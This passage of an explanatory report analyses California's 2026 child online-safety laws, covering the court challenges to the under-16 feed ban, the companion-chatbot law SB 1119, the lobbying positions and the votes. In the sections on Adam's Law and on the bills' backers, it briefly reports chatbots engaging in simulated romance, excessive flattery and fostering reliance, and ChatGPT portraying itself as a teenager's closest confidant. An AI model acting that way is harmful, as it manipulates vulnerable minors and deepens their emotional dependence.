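| AB 302 (Bauer-Kahan), on addictive feeds | School districts, county education offices and charter schools | 2027–28 school year | The Legislature's lawyers flagged no state cost for review |
| SB 1128 (Stern), on school-issued devices | The same local bodies, and the state Department of Education | 2027–28 school year for schools; 1 July 2027 for the department | Mainly staff time, since it doesn't require schools to buy anything |
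| AB 2071 (Hoover), on digital wellness | The state Department of Education | 1 January 2028 | "Minor and absorbable", according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations |

AB 302 deals with clubs and teams that organize themselves on social media. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 302* (2026), bars schools from excluding pupils from an extracurricular activity for not having or using an addictive feed, and from using such feeds as their only way of contacting pupils or parents. The summary at the top of that page describes an unrelated early draft about the personal data of judges and elected officials.

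A soccer coach who announces practice times only on Instagram can keep the page but will also have to send the times another way, such as by email or on a notice board. At a committee hearing recorded by CalMatters, a speaker said she had tried "very hard" to get her children's middle school to use something besides Instagram for its spirit weeks, when pupils dress up to daily themes.

AB 302 complements AB 1709, because a platform may respond to the ban on addictive features by excluding everyone under 16. But that ban begins in January 2027, and AB 302 doesn't apply until the next school year. If Instagram closed the accounts of younger teenagers in January, a 14-year-old could miss team announcements until summer, so schools would be wise to change earlier. AB 302 also sets no penalty, so parents will mostly have to rely on complaints to the school or district.

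SB 1128 stops schools from requiring children in kindergarten or transitional kindergarten (the year before kindergarten) to take a school-issued device home, except in a specified circumstance, according to CalMatters' *SB 1128* (2026). A teacher who sets reading practice on a tablet will normally have to offer a version that children can do without taking the tablet home. Schools can still let families borrow devices. The law does not limit screen time in class or the laptops that older pupils take home.

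The law encourages schools to review their screen-time policies with teachers and others. The Department of Education must publish advice on suitable screen time for each grade and on how to turn take-home devices into classroom ones. An earlier draft would have required the department to write model policies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Education's *SB 1128* (2026). The final version requires resources and guidance instead, which give districts less to adopt directly.

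Elise Choi, a student from Orange County, helped write AB 2071 after taking a break from social media, and the bill would originally have required health classes to teach how social media and AI affect mental health, according to The 74's *California students author new ‘digital wellness’ bill, say phone bans fall short* (2026). By mid-April, lawmakers had replaced that requirement with a state plan.

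The signed text on GovBuddy requires the plan to recommend teaching materials for each level of school, explain how to keep lessons current, help schools with little technology, involve families, measure whether the teaching works and support teacher training. It suggests that technology companies could help with the training where appropriate. Their engineers know the products well, but a company that earns money from teenagers' attention has an interest in what teachers say about it.

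AB 2071 costs little because it doesn't require schools to do anything, in 2027 or after the plan appears, unless the Legislature or their own district adopts the plan. The package's teaching requirement is in AB 2298, the digital literacy law.

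## Free-speech challenges and federal preemption

Technology companies have challenged in court AB 1709, which bans addictive features for users under 16. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and that a federal law, Section 230, preempts (overrides) it. News coverage of the package reports no suit against the other 12 laws, although a challenge to a less prominent one could have gone unreported.

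### The suits over AB 1709

Google, Meta and TikTok each sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 4 November 2026. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) gives the details of the three complaints:

| Plaintiff | Federal court | Case number | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Northern District of California (San Jose) | 5:26-cv-13204 | Parents' right to choose |
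| Meta | Northern District of California (San Francisco) | 3:26-cv-13201 | Its own editorial discretion |
| TikTok | Central District of California (Los Angeles) | 2:26-cv-12965 | The need to redesign its service for younger users |

Each company wants a court to stop Bonta from enforcing the challenged provisions against its own services, so if only Meta won, TikTok would still be bound by the act.

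Reports from the week of the filings mention neither a hearing date nor a motion for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the act while the case continues. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order. Without an injunction, the ban begins on 1 January 2027. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the complaints, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* (2026).

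The same companies are already losing a similar challenge to SB 976, the 2024 act that requires parental consent for addictive feeds. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila in San Jose refused to block its feed rule. Later that month he refused to block it during the appeal, because the companies hadn't shown that complying would harm them irreparably, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the companies took their request to the Ninth Circuit in September and that Bonta filed his opposition on 6 October.

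SB 976 also makes it harder for the companies to claim that AB 1709 would harm them. SB 976 already requires them to have a non-personalized feed for users they know are minors and whose parents haven't consented. AB 1709 goes further, but the companies don't have to design a non-personalized feed from scratch.

Davila's ruling doesn't bind other trial judges. TikTok lost its challenge to SB 976 in his court and has now sued in Los Angeles, where a different judge could disagree with him. A Ninth Circuit decision on SB 976 would bind both districts, so it may largely settle the feed dispute under AB 1709.

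### Whether ranking posts is speech

A law that doesn't restrict speech needs only a rational purpose to survive, so the companies first have to show that a personalized feed is a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited large platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of ways the laws could apply. But the majority said that Facebook and YouTube engage in expression when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds, much as a newspaper editor does in choosing articles. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true of "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online".

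The Ninth Circuit didn't resolve that question when it ruled on SB 976 in September 2025. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, it described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences. JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* reports that the analysis is "fact intensive" and differs between platforms, so the trade association NetChoice couldn't make the argument on behalf of its members. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately over SB 976, with evidence about their own feeds.

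That evidence didn't persuade Davila. Meta's software, for example, estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines the estimates into one score. Davila distinguished this step from content moderation, in which a company applies written rules against content such as nudity or hate speech. He reasoned that those rules express a moral judgment, but a company that shows someone cat videos hasn't decided that cats are good. He described the feed as only "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

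The companies replied that their engineers choose the software's goals. Davila answered that a decision to maximize engagement isn't a message. The companies also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records in their marketing. There, the sales pitch was already speech and the data made it more effective, whereas Davila found no underlying message in the feeds.

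Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, called the ruling a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila's reasoning has weak points. The Supreme Court has protected a parade whose organizers had no single clear message, so a feed may not need one either. Davila also understates the overlap between moderation and ranking, since he acknowledged that moderation can demote posts as well as remove them.

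YouTube's limit on how often teenagers see videos that idealize certain body types may be Google's best example. The limit expresses a judgment about content, because people at the company chose the subject and decided that repetition was harmful, but the software needs a viewer's history to apply it. Davila would probably answer that one expressive element doesn't make the whole feed expressive, as he answered Meta's argument about moderation. A higher court could still protect that element and leave the rest of the ban in place.

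His ruling didn't address autoplay. The Dispute Index reports that Google's First Amendment claim concerns only the feed rule and that its objection to the autoplay rule relies on Section 230. Relying on Section 230 seems sensible, because a video's content is the same whether it starts automatically or by hand. But a federal judge dismissed the Section 230 claim against Utah's limits on autoplay and notifications for minors (Axios' *Judge tosses part of social media giants' lawsuit over Utah age rules* (2024)).

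### Whether children have a right to recommended posts

The First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as those who produce it, and children have much of this protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because the state couldn't simply decide which ideas were unsuitable for them.

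The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation made this argument against SB 976 in the Ninth Circuit. Writing for EFF in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, Mackey (2026) argues that the act keeps young people from using tools that bring them other users' speech. On this view, teenagers' own rights are at stake even if the feed isn't the company's expression.

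Davila rejected a similar argument because minors can still search for any post. The companies had cited a 2000 case in which cable operators responded to a federal law by taking sexual channels off the air for two-thirds of the day, whereas SB 976 removes nothing from a platform.

Search is a poor substitute for recommendations when someone doesn't know what to look for. A 14-year-old with a rare illness may never learn that other patients her age post about it. But a right to read what those patients write doesn't obviously include a right to have software find them for her. AB 1709 also still lets her follow people and receive their messages, so the state probably has the better argument, as long as platforms keep accounts open to her.

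Meta told the Associated Press that it would have to either remove features that keep teenagers' experiences age-appropriate or cut thousands of teenagers off from friends and family. Teenagers would lose far more than recommendations if Meta closed their accounts, but closing them would be Meta's choice.

AB 1709 doesn't let parents consent, which gives the companies an argument they didn't have against SB 976. The Court in *Brown* criticized a law that enforced "what the State thinks parents ought to want", and AB 1709 overrides a parent who wants her 15-year-old to have a ranked feed. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* describes the new suits as mostly a repeat of the old ones, which is fair on whether feeds are speech but less fair on parental consent. The consent argument still might not have changed Davila's decision, because his answer about minors'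 rights relied on search.

### The level of scrutiny and what the state must prove

If AB 1709 does restrict speech, a court must then decide whether the restriction depends on the speech's content, meaning its subject or message. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Most such laws fail this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

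In its 2025 ruling on SB 976, the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule that minors' accounts start in private mode, finding that it was content-neutral and passed intermediate scrutiny. The court found the rule on like counts content-based and held that it failed strict scrutiny because the state could instead have encouraged sites to "offer voluntary content filters", according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*.

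Davila concluded in 2024 that SB 976's definition of an addictive feed, which AB 1709 shares, wasn't content-based. It treats a ranked feed about algebra the same way as one about dieting. The companies can reply that the definition covers posts by users but not a streaming service's ranked rows of its own films, and that the act exempts shopping and review sites. TikTok compares its feed to the recommendations that "bookstores, TV networks and streaming services all use". But a law can distinguish between kinds of service without distinguishing between ideas, so intermediate scrutiny seems more likely.

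The age checks raise a separate problem because they also affect adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Texas could lawfully keep that material from minors, so the majority treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny.

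*Paxton* helps California defend the age checks, but only if the state may keep ranked feeds from children. Most posts in those feeds are lawful for a 14-year-old to read, unlike the material in the Texas case. Google could therefore argue that the ruling doesn't apply, and California could answer that it isn't withholding the posts.

A court could also find a challenge to the checks too early. Davila refused to decide one against SB 976 in 2024 because the state hadn't written its rules, which are still unfinished. The Ninth Circuit further strengthened California's position in March 2026 by lifting the block on the 2022 design code's duty to estimate ages (Grande, 2026, *9th Circ. Partially Lifts Block On Calif. Kids' Privacy Law*).

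The level of scrutiny also determines how much evidence California needs. Under intermediate scrutiny, it must show that the harm is real and that the ban would directly reduce it, but it doesn't need scientific certainty. Under strict scrutiny, the Supreme Court in *Brown* required a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, and California's studies showed only a correlation. In the SB 976 case, Bonta says he has presented "an abundance of evidence" that personalized feeds cause poor sleep, anxiety, depression and negative self-image, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions*.

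Google's parental controls and the limits that Meta accepted in its August settlement would weigh heavily against a ban under strict scrutiny, because both are less restrictive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state may, within reason, choose a stricter rule than it needs.

### Rulings on other states' laws

Other states have restricted minors' use of social media, with mixed results in court. Rulings on four of those laws are the most useful for judging AB 1709.

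| State | Main rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Age checks, and limits on autoplay and notifications for minors | A federal judge blocked the law under the First Amendment in September 2024 |
| Mississippi | Parental consent before a minor opens an account | The Supreme Court let the law take effect during an appeal in August 2025 |
| Florida | No accounts under 14, and parental consent at 14 and 15, on platforms with addictive features | The Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce the law during an appeal in November 2025 |
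| Virginia | One hour a day on each platform for users under 16, unless a parent changes the limit | A federal judge blocked the law in February 2026 |

Florida's case is the most encouraging for California. Florida's law is stricter than AB 1709 because it denies some children an account altogether, yet the appeals court thought it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. The court noted that the law applied only to platforms with particular features and left children free to use others. California can make that argument more strongly, since AB 1709 lets a child stay on the same platform.

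The Utah judge applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out services built around social interaction. AB 1709 isn't limited to social media, so that reasoning applies less well to it. Virginia's limit was also different, because after an hour it kept a child from everything on the platform, including lessons and news.

The Mississippi order offers California limited help because the Supreme Court gave no reasons for it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional but that NetChoice hadn't shown enough harm to justify blocking it immediately. None of the lower-court rulings binds a judge in California.

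### Chatbot output and Adam's Law

Adam's Law (SB 1119) raises the question of whether a chatbot's output is speech. The main ruling so far comes from the lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer, the Florida teenager. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. But she allowed Character Technologies, the chatbot's maker, to invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could review her decision.

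Davila's reasoning about feeds could help California here too, because the model predicts the words of each reply from the conversation and no employee chooses them. But chatbot companies have a stronger argument than social media companies, because they write detailed instructions about their chatbots' values, tone and subjects, and people read the replies for their meaning. A child who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution receives information and opinions, just as she would from a book. Courts will probably protect at least her right to receive them, even if they don't regard the chatbot as a speaker.

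In that case, the act's duties would face different tests.

| Duty toward children | Likely test | Difficulty for the state |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour and two-hour default limits | Intermediate scrutiny, because the limits apply to every subject | Moderate |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | A lenient test for factual disclosures by businesses | Low |
| Measures against simulated romance, excessive flattery and encouraging reliance | Strict scrutiny, because the rules depend on what the chatbot says | High |
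| Ban on diagnosing or treating health problems | Uncertain | Moderate to high |
| Risk assessment before release | Possibly strict scrutiny | High |

The time limits resemble the Virginia law because they cut children off from useful as well as harmful material. California could argue that a long conversation with a simulated friend carries risks whatever its subject. But the definition of a companion chatbot probably covers ChatGPT, so the limits would also stop a teenager who had spent two hours using it to study chemistry.

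The list of forbidden behaviors is the part of the act most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A rule against telling a child "I love you" regulates the content of speech. The state would have a stronger case for banning claims to be human, because the First Amendment gives little protection to false statements that sell a product, and a still stronger case for banning sexual material involving a child. The ban on "encouraging reliance" is harder to defend, since a novel or a song may also encourage it. The act requires only "reasonable measures," which makes the rule less strict, but it still regulates speech based on content.

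The health rule raises a newer free-speech question because in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which concerned Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors, the Supreme Court treated a counselor's talk therapy as speech. The Colorado law targeted one view of sexuality and gender, while California's rule bars chatbots from treating a child's condition regardless of the view they express. That difference should help California, although the rule still restricts conversations by subject.

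The risk assessments may be harder to defend, because they resemble the impact assessments in the 2022 design code that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Adam's Law requires operators to assess whether a chatbot could cause severe psychological harm, and the chatbot's words are the most likely cause of such harm. California can argue that a company is testing its own product, as a carmaker would, and isn't judging what other people wrote.

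The AI notice is relatively safe from a free-speech challenge because it is short and true. NetChoice is challenging a more controversial message, the mental health warning in AB 56 of 2025, which isn't part of the package. The group argues that the state can't force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

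### Preemption by the federal children's privacy law

A federal law can override a state law if it contains a provision that does so, or if a company can't obey both. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 requires a service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed to children or its operator knows the child's age. It also bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its rules.

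In *Jones v. Google* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that this wording lets states punish conduct that COPPA already prohibits. It is less certain whether states can impose stricter rules. For example, COPPA might let a parent consent to a data use that AB 2246, the new design code, forbids. A company could argue that the state law is therefore inconsistent with COPPA, and the state would answer that the company can obey both laws by not using the data.

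The risk of COPPA preemption affects only part of the package. COPPA doesn't cover 13- to 17-year-olds, so states are much freer to protect these teenagers' data. AB 1709 is also fairly safe from a COPPA challenge because it limits what a platform may do with a feed, and the companies' complaints don't rely on COPPA.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws, restrict some federal broadband money for states that have them, and draft a federal law to replace them.

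The executive order says that the proposed federal law shouldn't override state protections for children, but it doesn't bar the task force from challenging those protections. The order can't cancel a California law by itself, so to defeat Adam's Law, the task force would have to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for such a federal law. States could keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI produced the images. SB 1276 would fit that exception because it covers such material however it was made. Adam's Law and SB 867, the ban on chatbot toys, fit less clearly because both apply specifically to AI.

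The child safety bills in Congress differ on how far they would override state laws. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, reintroduced in May 2025, would set a national minimum and let states adopt stricter protections. The House version from December 2025 would override state laws that "relate to" its provisions, a phrase that courts often read broadly. In March 2026, a House committee approved the KIDS Act, a larger package that combined a version of the House bill with rules for chatbots.

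Neither approach had become law when Newsom signed California's package. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, although members can reintroduce them. A law on the Senate's model would leave most of the package in place, but one on the House's model could displace AB 1709, AB 2246 and much of Adam's Law without any court deciding whether they violate the First Amendment.

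### The laws from most to least exposed

This ranking considers both the strength of the legal objections and the likelihood that someone will bring them.

| Rank | Law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB 1709, addictive features | Three companies have sued, and the act overrides parents' choices |
| 2 | SB 1119, companion chatbots | Several duties depend on what the chatbot says, and federal AI legislation could displace it |
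| 3 | AB 2246, design code | Its coverage partly depends on content, and some of its terms are vague |
| 4 | AB 1946, reports of CSAM | It penalizes platforms over users' posts and may cover some protected images |
| 5 | SB 867, chatbot toys | It bans products that converse, and it applies specifically to AI |
| 6 | AB 1856, age signals | It affects adults' access to apps, but accepts an age that nobody has checked |
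| 7 | SB 1276, AI-generated images | Only images of invented children raise much doubt |
| 8 | AB 2, damages | It adds no duty, so challenges will mostly concern individual claims |
| 9 | AB 1159, student data | It regulates data more than speech, and COPPA covers only younger pupils |
| 10–13 | AB 302, SB 1128, AB 2071 and AB 2298, schools | They mainly direct public schools and agencies, which the state controls |

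AB 1709 comes first mainly because the companies are already in court. Adam's Law may be legally weaker than AB 1709, since California has so far successfully defended its feed rule, while nobody has tested the list of chatbot behaviors in court. The largest AI companies can afford to bring a constitutional challenge.

AB 1946 would rank higher on legal risk alone. It makes platforms pay for failing to remove what users post, which is close to the liability that Section 230 was written to prevent. But no company is known to have challenged the similar 2023 law, and few would want to be seen fighting a duty to remove images of child abuse.

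AB 2 ranks low because a company that wins with a Section 230 defense defeats one claim but leaves the act in force. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected that defense in the Los Angeles case in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

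## Who backed the laws and who opposed them

No legislator voted against AB 1709, the ban on addictive features, when it got final approval on 31 August 2026. Most of the debate had taken place earlier, in committee hearings and private talks over the wording. The dispute was not simply between child safety groups and technology companies. Civil liberties and LGBTQ groups opposed AB 1709, and OpenAI supported the chatbot law named after the Raine family's son, even though the family is suing the company.

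### Positions on the main bills

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it or leads the campaign for it. Its authors are legislators.

| Law | Backed it | Opposed it or asked for changes |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1709, addictive features | Common Sense Media and the state's Commission on the Status of Women and Girls (co-sponsors); EPIC, after amendments | ACLU California Action, EFF, the Trevor Project, LGBT Tech, TechNet; Meta, Google and TikTok, which sued |
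| AB 2, damages | Common Sense Media (sponsor) | Chamber of Progress |
| SB 1119, companion chatbots | Common Sense Media, Children Now, Encode, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Los Angeles Unified School District; OpenAI, from August | TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce, American Innovators Network |
| SB 867, chatbot toys | Children Now (sponsor) | Reason Foundation |

In a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of AB 1709, the Trevor Project, LGBT Tech, EFF and others argued that the bill violated young people's right to speak and get information online and burdened adults' speech too. They were objecting to an account ban that lawmakers dropped in July, so some of the groups may have disliked the signed act less. EFF (2026) still asked Newsom to veto it. Support came from the right as well as the left, including the California Family Council, a conservative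 Christian group.

Maria Raine testified for the chatbot bill. She told lawmakers she had read transcripts in which ChatGPT portrayed itself as her son's closest confidant, according to Particle News' *California bill to police AI chatbots for kids clears first Senate panel*.

Large technology companies mostly left the public argument over that bill to trade groups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists no large technology companies on either side. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The coalition said severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret because children's development and resilience vary so much.

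TechNet objected that SB 243, the 2025 chatbot law, had only just taken effect, so nobody knew whether it was working. It also argued that fixed time limits were wrong for a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for school work. The second objection is a good one because the law probably covers ChatGPT, but lawmakers kept the limits.

Some of the bill's allies thought it was too weak. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children.

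Attorney General Rob Bonta, who isn't on the committee's list, contributed mainly through the courts. He and other attorneys general reached the settlement with Meta days before the final votes.

### Votes and money

The Senate passed AB 1709 by 39–0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1709*, and the Assembly's final vote was 78–0, according to GovBuddy. AB 2 passed 37–0 in the Senate and 73–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2*. The Senate approved an early version of SB 1119 by 39–0, and the Legislature passed the final version on 31 August.

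All of these votes were bipartisan. Democrats hold about three-quarters of the seats in each house, so totals this high required most Republicans' votes too. AB 1709 had 39 Democratic and nine Republican authors and coauthors. The only votes against it came in two Assembly committees, each of which passed it 13–1. California legislators who dislike a popular bill often don't vote on it, but at most two Assembly members didn't vote on the final version.

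Joe Patterson, a Republican who helped write AB 2, said legislators "from progressives to conservatives all agree" about addictive platforms, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed*.

It is hard to say what companies spent on these bills. California's disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not the amount for each. The sums on record are broader:

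- Meta spent a record amount on lobbying in 2025, and technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to outside groups active in the state's 2026 legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).
- Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying from January to March 2026, as Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) calculates.

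The companies were also opposing other AI rules and trying to shape bills on data centers, so they probably spent much of this money on those efforts.

### The ballot measure before the bill

Californians can put a proposed law to a statewide vote by collecting enough petition signatures. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill of 2025, Common Sense Media and OpenAI each planned a ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's included new bans on the AI systems children could use.

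On 9 January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would have required age assurance, given parents control over children's use, and barred chatbots from manipulating children through emotional dependence or simulated romance. Two unnamed people said OpenAI would commit at least $10 million to the campaign, according to an account summarized by The Gentle Light. The organizations said they might withdraw the measure if the Legislature acted quickly.

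Other child safety groups criticized the plan. Children Now objected to "numerous loopholes" and limits on enforcement. One critic told LAist that if voters approved the measure, changing it later would take a two-thirds vote of the Legislature, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. In March a coalition published an open letter against letting OpenAI write its own regulations. The partners behind the measure later halted their campaign.

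SB 1119 built on the measure's framework. The bill OpenAI endorsed in August was an expanded version of a plan the company had accepted in January.

### What lawmakers conceded

Amendments over the summer changed SB 1119 considerably.

| Subject | Version of 25 June | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before release and before major updates |
| Independent audits | Every year | Every two years, starting in 2029 for large operators and 2032 for smaller ones |
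| Response to danger | Alert a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | Alert a linked parent or offer a direct crisis line, if the threat is credible and imminent |
| Memory | Off unless a parent agrees | The same under 16, but operators with effective controls can turn it on at 16 and 17 |
| Advertising in chats | Measures to prevent it | Labeled ads allowed if they match an interest the child expressed in that session |
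| Push notifications | Off during set hours | Off at all hours unless a parent turns them on |
| Simulated romance | Not on the list of harmful behaviors | On the list |

Industry gained from most of these changes, but children's advocates won stricter rules on notifications and romance. Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted a stronger bill, had asked for one of the looser rules, audits every two years.

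TechNet had also complained that companies would face two sets of duties toward minors, one under SB 243 and one under the new bill. Lawmakers removed the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties toward known minors, which seems to have created the six-month gap in 2027.

Families lost some of their power to sue. The June version let any child who suffered actual harm from a violation sue, while the signed act allows suits over only some of its duties and sets minimum levels of emotional and financial harm. Amendments on 28 August, three days before the final vote, narrowed the right to sue, according to Politico reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*.

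Most of Adam's Law doesn't apply to companies that exclude minors. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) therefore overstates this by saying that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because the company doesn't allow users under 18.

### Why OpenAI supported the bill

KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064. The day after the veto, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. In her office's *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, accused the company of choosing more use over safety. Ten months later, OpenAI thanked her for her work on SB 1119.

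OpenAI (2026) explained its support for SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom dated 28 August. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. It praised the bill for recognizing that "AI is not social media" and for preserving useful features, including memory. SB 1119 lets the company keep serving minors if it takes reasonable precautions, whereas AB 1064 might have forced it to exclude them altogether.

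OpenAI had already built some of what the bill required. On 18 August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which gives users aged 13 to 17 stronger protections by default. Its rules already prohibited its models from engaging romantically with minors or claiming to be human. A smaller competitor might find the same duties much more expensive, although OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason for its position on the bill.

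The bill also fit a wider change in OpenAI's strategy. Forlini reports that in 2025 the company favored national rules and signaled support for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. When Congress failed to act, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, turned to what he called "reverse federalism". This meant persuading enough states to pass laws the industry could accept, which would then work as a national standard. He described the plan in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

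Some advocates told LAist that OpenAI made the January deal because it feared California would impose a ban. That fear would also help explain its support for SB 1119, since Common Sense Media had already shown it was willing to take a stricter proposal to voters. The Raines' lawsuit gave the company another reason to avoid a public fight over a bill named after Adam, but the lawsuit is not the deciding factor in any account of the negotiations.

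OpenAI's influence on the final wording is uncertain. A source told Forlini that the talks "occasionally got heightened" but couldn't say over what. An OpenAI spokesperson said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to reach Newsom in the last week of the session, but a person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that the two didn't speak directly. OpenAI's letter has the same date as the amendments that narrowed families' right to sue. The timing is consistent with a deal, but the company could also have been waiting to see the final text.

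### Why Newsom signed

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in 2025, but that autumn he also signed two child safety laws, SB 243 and the law on social media health warnings. The 2024 version of AB 2 died in the Senate and never reached him. AB 1064 is therefore the only clear case of a proposal he rejected in 2025 and accepted in another form in 2026.

Governor Newsom had objected that AB 1064 might amount to a ban. SB 1119 requires only reasonable measures, which met that objection and largely explains why he signed it. AB 1709 also became easier for him to sign in July, when legislators replaced its ban on accounts with a ban on features.

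Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, instead saw the veto as largely a victory for technology groups that had lobbied aggressively. On this view, the difference in 2026 was that OpenAI, the best-known chatbot company, stopped objecting. The two explanations are hard to separate because the wording that addressed Newsom's objection also made the bill acceptable to OpenAI.

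There is less evidence that Newsom changed his mind about the dangers. At the signing he said protections "must keep pace" with innovation, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). But when he vetoed AB 1064, he had already condemned the chatbot behavior the bill targeted. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube and Meta's settlement both came after the veto, and either could have made him more willing to act.

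Politics probably mattered too. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Gizmodo notes that he is widely expected to run for president in 2028, at a time when the public has turned against AI. In September 2026 he gave special attention to AI safeguards and to opposing President Trump, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026), and the 13 bills were the subject of his first signing ceremony. Presidential ambition explains why he held the ceremony better than why he signed the bills, since any governor would have found it awkward to veto AB 2 or AB 1709, which had passed without opposition.

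### What companies have done since

Meta criticized the feed ban on the day Newsom signed it, ABC News reported. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in November, and Snap did not join them. Coverage of the suits includes no reports that any of the three has decided to close the accounts of Californians under 16 or to release a version of its app without the banned features. Meta is changing how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook, but its August settlement requires those changes.

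Some chatbot companies had excluded minors before the law passed. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18, after lawsuits including one over Sewell Setzer's death. Anthropic already had an adults-only rule.

OpenAI intends to keep its teenage users, and ChatGPT for Teens will need more work before the main safety duties begin on 1 July 2027. The service has break reminders and "Quiet Hours", but the act also requires default time limits. Memory is a bigger problem because the act requires it to be off by default for users under 16. In its letter, OpenAI calls memory "integral" to the service because it helps the system recognize worrying patterns over time. OpenAI also writes that further study could "improve key provisions", so it may ask lawmakers to reconsider.

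## Comparison with other states and countries

James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, called the 13 laws the most far-reaching in the country, and The New York Times called the ban on addictive features for users under 16 the first of its kind. Steyer's claim is broadly right for the package, mainly because of its chatbot rules. Several states have gone further than California on particular points of social media regulation, although courts have blocked some of their laws.

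By July 2026, 21 states had passed laws on minors' use of social media, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Children's Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026). Lawyers and campaigners have called more than one of these states the first. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) names New York, whose SAFE for Kids Act requires a parent's consent before anyone under 18 gets an addictive feed. New York passed its act a few months before California passed SB 976 in 2024. But New York's rules don't take effect until 25 January 2027, while SB 976 already limits feeds for users a platform knows are minors.

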